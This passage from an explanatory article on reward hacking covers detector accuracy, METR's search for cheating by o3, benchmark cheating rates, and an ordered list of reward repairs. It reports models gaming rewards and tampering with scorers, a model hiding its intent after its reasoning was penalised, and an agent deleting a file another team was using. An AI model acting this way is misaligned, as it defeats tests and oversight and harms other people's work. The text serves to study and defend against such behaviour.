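Sahoo and Shenk tried another diagnostic that compares gains in the two rewards. It estimates their normal relationship from the first tenth of training. Within that tenth, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50.0 percent at step 15 to 33.3 percent at step 45, so the baseline came from a run that was already failing. A score for how lawyerly an answer looked also failed as a warning, because it depended mostly on length, which the reward was pushing up, and was soon near its maximum. Sahoo and Shenk conclude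 that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the reward it monitors.

The KL divergence from the starting model, which many developers track, was still only about 0.007 at step 45. This fits a warning in the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues that a policy can exploit a spurious feature while barely changing the total divergence.

Sahoo and Shenk describe the model's behaviour as strategic abstention and point out that nothing in the reward gave it a reason to answer. But they can't rule out a simpler cause, that the 256-token limit cut the answer off. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and the model's texts had grown to the limit. The length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, but only about 193 fitted within the limit.

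Running the trained model with a larger limit, as they suggest, would help distinguish the two explanations. Retraining with a 512-token limit would leave room for roughly 390 words, so the length reward would level off before responses reached the limit. The results come from one model and one training run, and the trained model answered only about 35 of the questions, too few to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

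### How often detectors are wrong

Shihab and colleagues combined six automatic detectors and tested them on 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Three experts had labelled the episodes. The detectors caught 81.7 percent of the real cases of reward hacking, and 78.4 percent of the episodes they flagged were real cases.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common hacking is. If one in five labelled episodes involved hacking, the detectors wrongly flagged about 5.6 percent of the honest episodes. With the same error rates, only about 13 percent of flags would be correct in a training run where 1 episode in 100 involves hacking. A designer could still use the flags to choose which episodes to read, but shouldn't stop a run because of a single flag.

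Reading only the highest-scoring episodes can miss failed attempts to cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for cheating in test runs of OpenAI's o3. METR, an evaluation group, inspected unusually high scores on some tasks and had another model review the outputs on others. Both methods had a very high false-positive rate. When METR read every run in the task families where high scores had exposed cheating, it found many more attempts, many of which had failed and so had not scored well.

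*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that a language model reviewer was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, while tests hidden from the agent added little. But a detector's verdict should not be part of the reward. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

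Public benchmarks measure how often finished models cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, lists a reward-hacking rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. These rates cover many kinds of exploits, including tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries, not just exploits of repeatable reward terms. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

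The rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives it 11 percent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Even a low rate can matter in use, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, as Gray Swan notes in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At 0.8 percent per opportunity, the chance of at least one exploit in 100 independent opportunities is about 55 percent. Even if a model starts with a low rate, its developer still has to test each new reward, because further training can change the model's behaviour.

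### The order of repair

Once a designer has found the term responsible, five repairs are possible. The table shows the effect of applying each one separately to the courier's waypoint bonus, with 200 steps, a visible clock and no discounting.

| Repair | Never deliver | Deliver at once | Wait 149 steps, then deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, b = 1 | 200 | 100 | 249 |
| Remove the bonus | 0 | 100 | 100 |
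| Replace it with a loop-neutral progress reward | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bound it: 1, ½, ¼, … | just under 2 | 100 | just under 102 |
| Gate it: pay only after delivery | 0 | 100 | 249 |
| Reduce its weight: b = 0.1 | 20 | 100 | 114.9 |

Removing the term comes first because the system can't exploit a term that no longer exists, and the designer has no new settings to choose. If the system completes the task less often without the term, it needed the guidance, and a loop-neutral reward can often provide that guidance without rewarding repetition. Such a reward requires a measure of progress that goes down when progress is lost. Neither repair gives the courier a reason to hurry, which still requires a discount factor or a small penalty per step.

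Some terms, such as a bonus for visiting a waypoint or for a polite answer, have no sensible measure of progress. Giving such a bonus only once, or making it saturate, limits how much the system can gain from it. This limit should come before gating because a gate controls when a term gives reward but not how much, so the gated courier in the table still gains 149 by waiting. Once the limit is low, a gate can remove the remaining reward for failed attempts, if the system already succeeds often enough to get some feedback.

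Adjusting the weight comes last because GRPO's normalisation can cancel it altogether, and because the right value depends on the horizon, the discount factor, how often the system succeeds and what it has already learned. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bare "Answer: Yes" would earn about −1.1 from their reward, while the trained model's texts averaged about 1.0. A reward for correctness would therefore need a weight above roughly 2 to make the short correct answer competitive, and a model that had collected less from length would need a smaller one. Alongside any new weight, they recommend two easier changes, which are asking for the answer first and ending the reward for extra length before the text reaches the limit.

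After a repair, the designer should repeat the horizon test and restart training from a checkpoint saved before the failure began. The household-task experiments showed that a late repair may not restore a collapsed model.
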